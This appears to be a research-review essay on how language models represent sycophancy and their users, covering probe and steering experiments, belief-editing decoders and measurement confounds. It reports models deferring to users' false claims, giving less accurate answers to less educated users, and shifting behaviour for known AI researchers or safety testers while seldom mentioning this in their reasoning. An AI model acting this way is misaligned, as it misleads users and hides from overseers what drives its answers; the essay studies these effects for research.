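*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's opinion. GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange of each conversation, and the user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B replied, and the researchers kept 500 replies that gave in and 500 that didn't for each model and each kind of sycophancy.

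They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual probe on factual conversations | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion conversations | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion conversations | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual conversations | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

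In Gemma, the two kinds look like nearly the same thing, while in Llama they look mostly separate.

I would not put much weight on the probe scores alone.

The researchers read the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had given in or held firm, so a probe there may detect only phrases like "you're right".

The steering results are more informative and support the same conclusion. In Gemma, either vector could move the sycophancy rate between 63% and 82%. In Llama, the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, and the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59. With the vectors swapped, the changes were only 11 and 19 points. Using two separate vectors also lowered Llama's opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined vector.

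When a user is wrong about metoprolol, factual sycophancy is what matters. Llama's results suggest that a vector can greatly change how readily a model adopts opinions while having much less effect on whether it accepts false claims. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar difference between social and factual sycophancy. An education vector might show it too, so we couldn't infer its effect on factual sycophancy from an experiment that measures only agreement with opinions.

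Sycophancy vectors can have specific but small effects. On a test with several rounds of pressure, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that their vector for agreeing with wrong claims made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5. That was 13 times the effect of their vector for agreeing with correct claims.

Some steering attempts have failed altogether, as in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). That paper also describes work by Genadi and colleagues, who could detect sycophancy in the residual stream but couldn't steer it there using their probes' directions. Steering worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers. A failed steering experiment may therefore mean that the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

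### Would an education direction have to overlap with it?

Nobody seems to have compared a sycophancy direction with a direction for the user's education. The obvious way to compare them is by cosine similarity, though a low value wouldn't show that education has no effect on deference.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with ready-made vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge", which other researchers had computed without sycophancy in mind. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, the vectors for doubting and scrutinising roles reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, even though their directions were largely unrelated to that vector's. An education vector could likewise change deference without resembling a sycophancy vector.

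This makes sense if the two directions matter at different stages. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a user's stated opinion enters the last token's vector several layers before the model retrieves its answer, and then biases retrieval towards the user's option. Disabling the attention heads responsible for this greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy mostly intact. The model's estimate of the user's education might affect how strongly the opinion biases retrieval, without itself pushing the model to agree.

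A better test than the cosine would be to steer the education estimate in an early layer and check whether the later activations move along the sycophancy direction. Researchers could then repeat the steering while keeping the later activations fixed along that direction. If steering then no longer changed deference, its effect probably depended on the shift along that direction.

A high cosine would also need careful interpretation. If GPT-3.5 role-plays college graduates as more assertive than school leavers, an education vector from those chats would partly represent assertiveness, and assertive users may get more agreement regardless of their education.

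### Editing the estimate with a decoder

Steering with a probe's weights often works poorly, as the reading probe in TalkTuner showed. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, developed an alternative in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They start from a model's *revealed belief*, their term for what its answers assume about the user. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

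The researchers generated prompts covering 80 attributes and kept those where the model's revealed belief matched the intended one. They then trained a decoder, a second copy of the language model that receives the first copy's activations and answers questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answers matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. So it was better at detecting how the model treated users than their actual gender, as a study of deference requires.

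To edit a belief, the researchers change the activations in 20 small steps, each of which makes the decoder more likely to give the desired answer. They then put the edited activations back into the original model and check whether its own answers change. Most of the edits they tried, which covered gender, country, occupation and religion, worked as long as the decoder could read every layer. A decoder that read only layer 15 identified attributes about as well but was much worse at changing the model's behaviour.

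They also strengthened small groups of neurons that they had linked to France, India or South Korea. The model began to treat users as coming from those countries, and the decoder's answers changed accordingly, even though the decoder hadn't been trained on such interventions. This suggests that the decoder picks up information the model uses.

Choi and colleagues mention sycophancy as a reason to study user models, but they did not measure deference or edit education. A good experiment could build on their edits to occupation by changing the user's occupation to cardiologist in the activations, having the user make the metoprolol claim in plain English, and testing whether the model agrees more. The word "cardiologist" would not appear in the text, so attention couldn't retrieve it. But the editing procedure can change any of the activations, so the researchers would need to check that it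 hadn't also altered the model's representation of facts about metoprolol.

Holmov and colleagues found that changing a model's estimate of its user's intent changed whether it refused a request.

### When lower accuracy looks like deference

Less educated users may get worse answers. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found lower accuracy for users who said they had less education. These users may also find it harder to notice the mistakes.

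Steering that lowers accuracy also makes deference harder to measure. Suppose a model answers 79% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly, so it picks each wrong option 7% of the time. Steering it towards low education lowers its accuracy to 61% and raises that rate to 13%. If a user then wrongly says the answer is B, the steered model would pick B more often than the unsteered model even if both ignored the user.

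| | Picks B when the user makes no claim | Picks B when the user says B | Deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 7% | 20% | 13 points |
| Steering towards low education | 13% | 26% | 13 points |

Agreement with the user rose from 20% to 26%, but only because the model made more mistakes. The user's claim had the same influence as before.

Subtracting the rate without a claim removes most, but not all, of the problem. Steering that makes a model less accurate probably also makes it less certain, and a less certain model defers more often. It would then defer more even if it rated the user no more reliable than before. To rule this out, experimenters could compare the steered and unsteered models only on questions where both are equally confident when the user makes no claim.

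*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) comes close to the right design. It measures nine models' accuracy on ten-option questions without any information about the user. It then adds a user who strongly believes a wrong answer, with and without personal details, and records accuracy and agreement with the user. A steering experiment would also need to measure accuracy with steering on when the user makes no claim.

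Steering the model's estimate of the user towards less education also shortened its answers in TalkTuner, which makes written answers harder to grade for deference. A short reply to the metoprolol claim might say only "Talk to your doctor before changing your medication". A grader could count that as a failure to correct the user, when the model had only left out detail.

All of this would exaggerate deference to *less* educated users. The Llama-2 blog post found that the model deferred to educated ones, so a loss of accuracy from steering towards low education can't easily explain its result. But strong steering in any direction can damage a model's arithmetic, so the check is still necessary.

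Steering may also make a model more likely to agree with any statement, whether or not it is true. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy and found that it also reduced agreement with true statements. The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the direction affected both equally.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) shows how to check for this problem. It repeated a test with the "agree" and "disagree" options in reverse order, compared steering the prompt with steering only the model's reply, and tried random vectors of the same size. For an education vector, the most telling check would be whether agreement also rises when the user asks about a claim without asserting it.

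### What recent models do with what they infer

Outside researchers can't steer closed models such as Claude or GPT, because they have no access to the activations. They can only change what the prompt reveals about the user and look at the answers.

*What gives you away* found that steering three small open models' estimates of the user towards higher socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%. A follow-up tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 with conversations written for two users. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary.

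Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, a difference of less than 2%. But when the author then asked it to guess their current incomes, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same general pattern.

Advice about medical symptoms, promotions, investments and careers also changed little with the user's apparent identity, but book and travel recommendations changed more. The models recommended more romance novels in reply to a cheerful message with an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers in reply to a blunt one. The author guesses that training has taught these models not to use inferences about the user where doing so would look like discrimination.

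These were informal tests with few prompts, and Gemini may have worked out the incomes only when asked. But they show that what a model can infer about its user doesn't always affect its answer. It is less clear whether this applies to expertise, because giving more weight to a cardiologist's opinion seems like common sense, while recommending a lower salary to a poorer user looks like discrimination.

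*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on how models treat particular people. The experiment gave Claude 280 user identities through the coding tool Claude Code, which includes the user's email address in the prompt. A quarter were well-known people in AI. The others were invented employees of those people's organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma or grading another answer.

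Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. It also gave slightly lower grades. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion.

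The researchers then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the decrease was statistically significant in 16. The most influential people varied by model, though, and Askell ranked only 45th in a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

In the main Claude runs, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of the trials that the researchers checked. Among the 24 models, older ones such as GLM-4.6 mentioned it in up to 64% of cases, while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether its estimate of the user affected the answer.

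Zhong and colleagues also tested stated expertise, using 32 invented employees of AI companies and changing only the sentence that described their work. When the user's stated job was testing AI models for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, more than it did for the average famous researcher. With reasoning switched off, the fall was only 1.7 points, whereas the effect of famous names kept at least 80% of its size. A stated job thus seems to work partly differently from a recognised name, depending more on what the model writes to itself before answering.

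None of these tasks had the user assert something false. The closest was one of 21 follow-up questions, which asked Claude how likely it would be to reverse its decision if the user pushed back hard. Famous users generally made Claude's answers to the follow-up questions more hesitant, and the change was significant for 15 of the 21. But the question about pushback measured only whether Claude predicted it would give in, not whether it did. In pilot tests, the effects also tended to be absent when a task had a clear right answer that Claude nearly always gave, which is also true of simple factual questions.

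### From small open models to the largest ones

Much of the steering evidence comes from open models with 3B to 14B parameters, though Cheng and colleagues steered a 70B model, and Kumar and Chopra steered models of 20B to 32B. The most widely used models are closed, and there are several reasons to expect different results from them.

Larger models can answer more questions correctly, so a user's opinion could sway them on fewer. A model that solves every grade-school maths problem with confidence may ignore an educated user's wrong answer to one, but still defer to the same user on a question about rare diseases. A fair comparison between models of different sizes would use questions that are equally hard for each model.

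Training may also have reduced how much a model's estimate of its user affects its answers. Self-described experts swayed GPT-OSS-20B but not GPT-5.4, which might still represent them as experts without changing its answers.

Reasoning before answering also affects how readily a model defers. Writing out several pages gives a model many chances to find the user's mistake, but also to generate reasons for trusting a cardiologist. The experiments on stated jobs suggest that reasoning can strengthen the effect of what users say about themselves. Results from models that answer immediately, such as Llama-2-Chat-13B, provide little evidence about which of these effects is stronger.

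Gemma (12B) and Llama (8B), both small by current standards, seem to represent the relationship between factual and opinion sycophancy differently, so the relationship between education and deference may also vary between models.

Asking a large model what it has inferred about its user is a poor substitute for examining its activations. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B directly about the gender of real users, it was right at most 26% of the time, far less often than the 8B model. The decoder applied to the 70B model's activations was right 47% of the time, so the activations held information missing from its answers.
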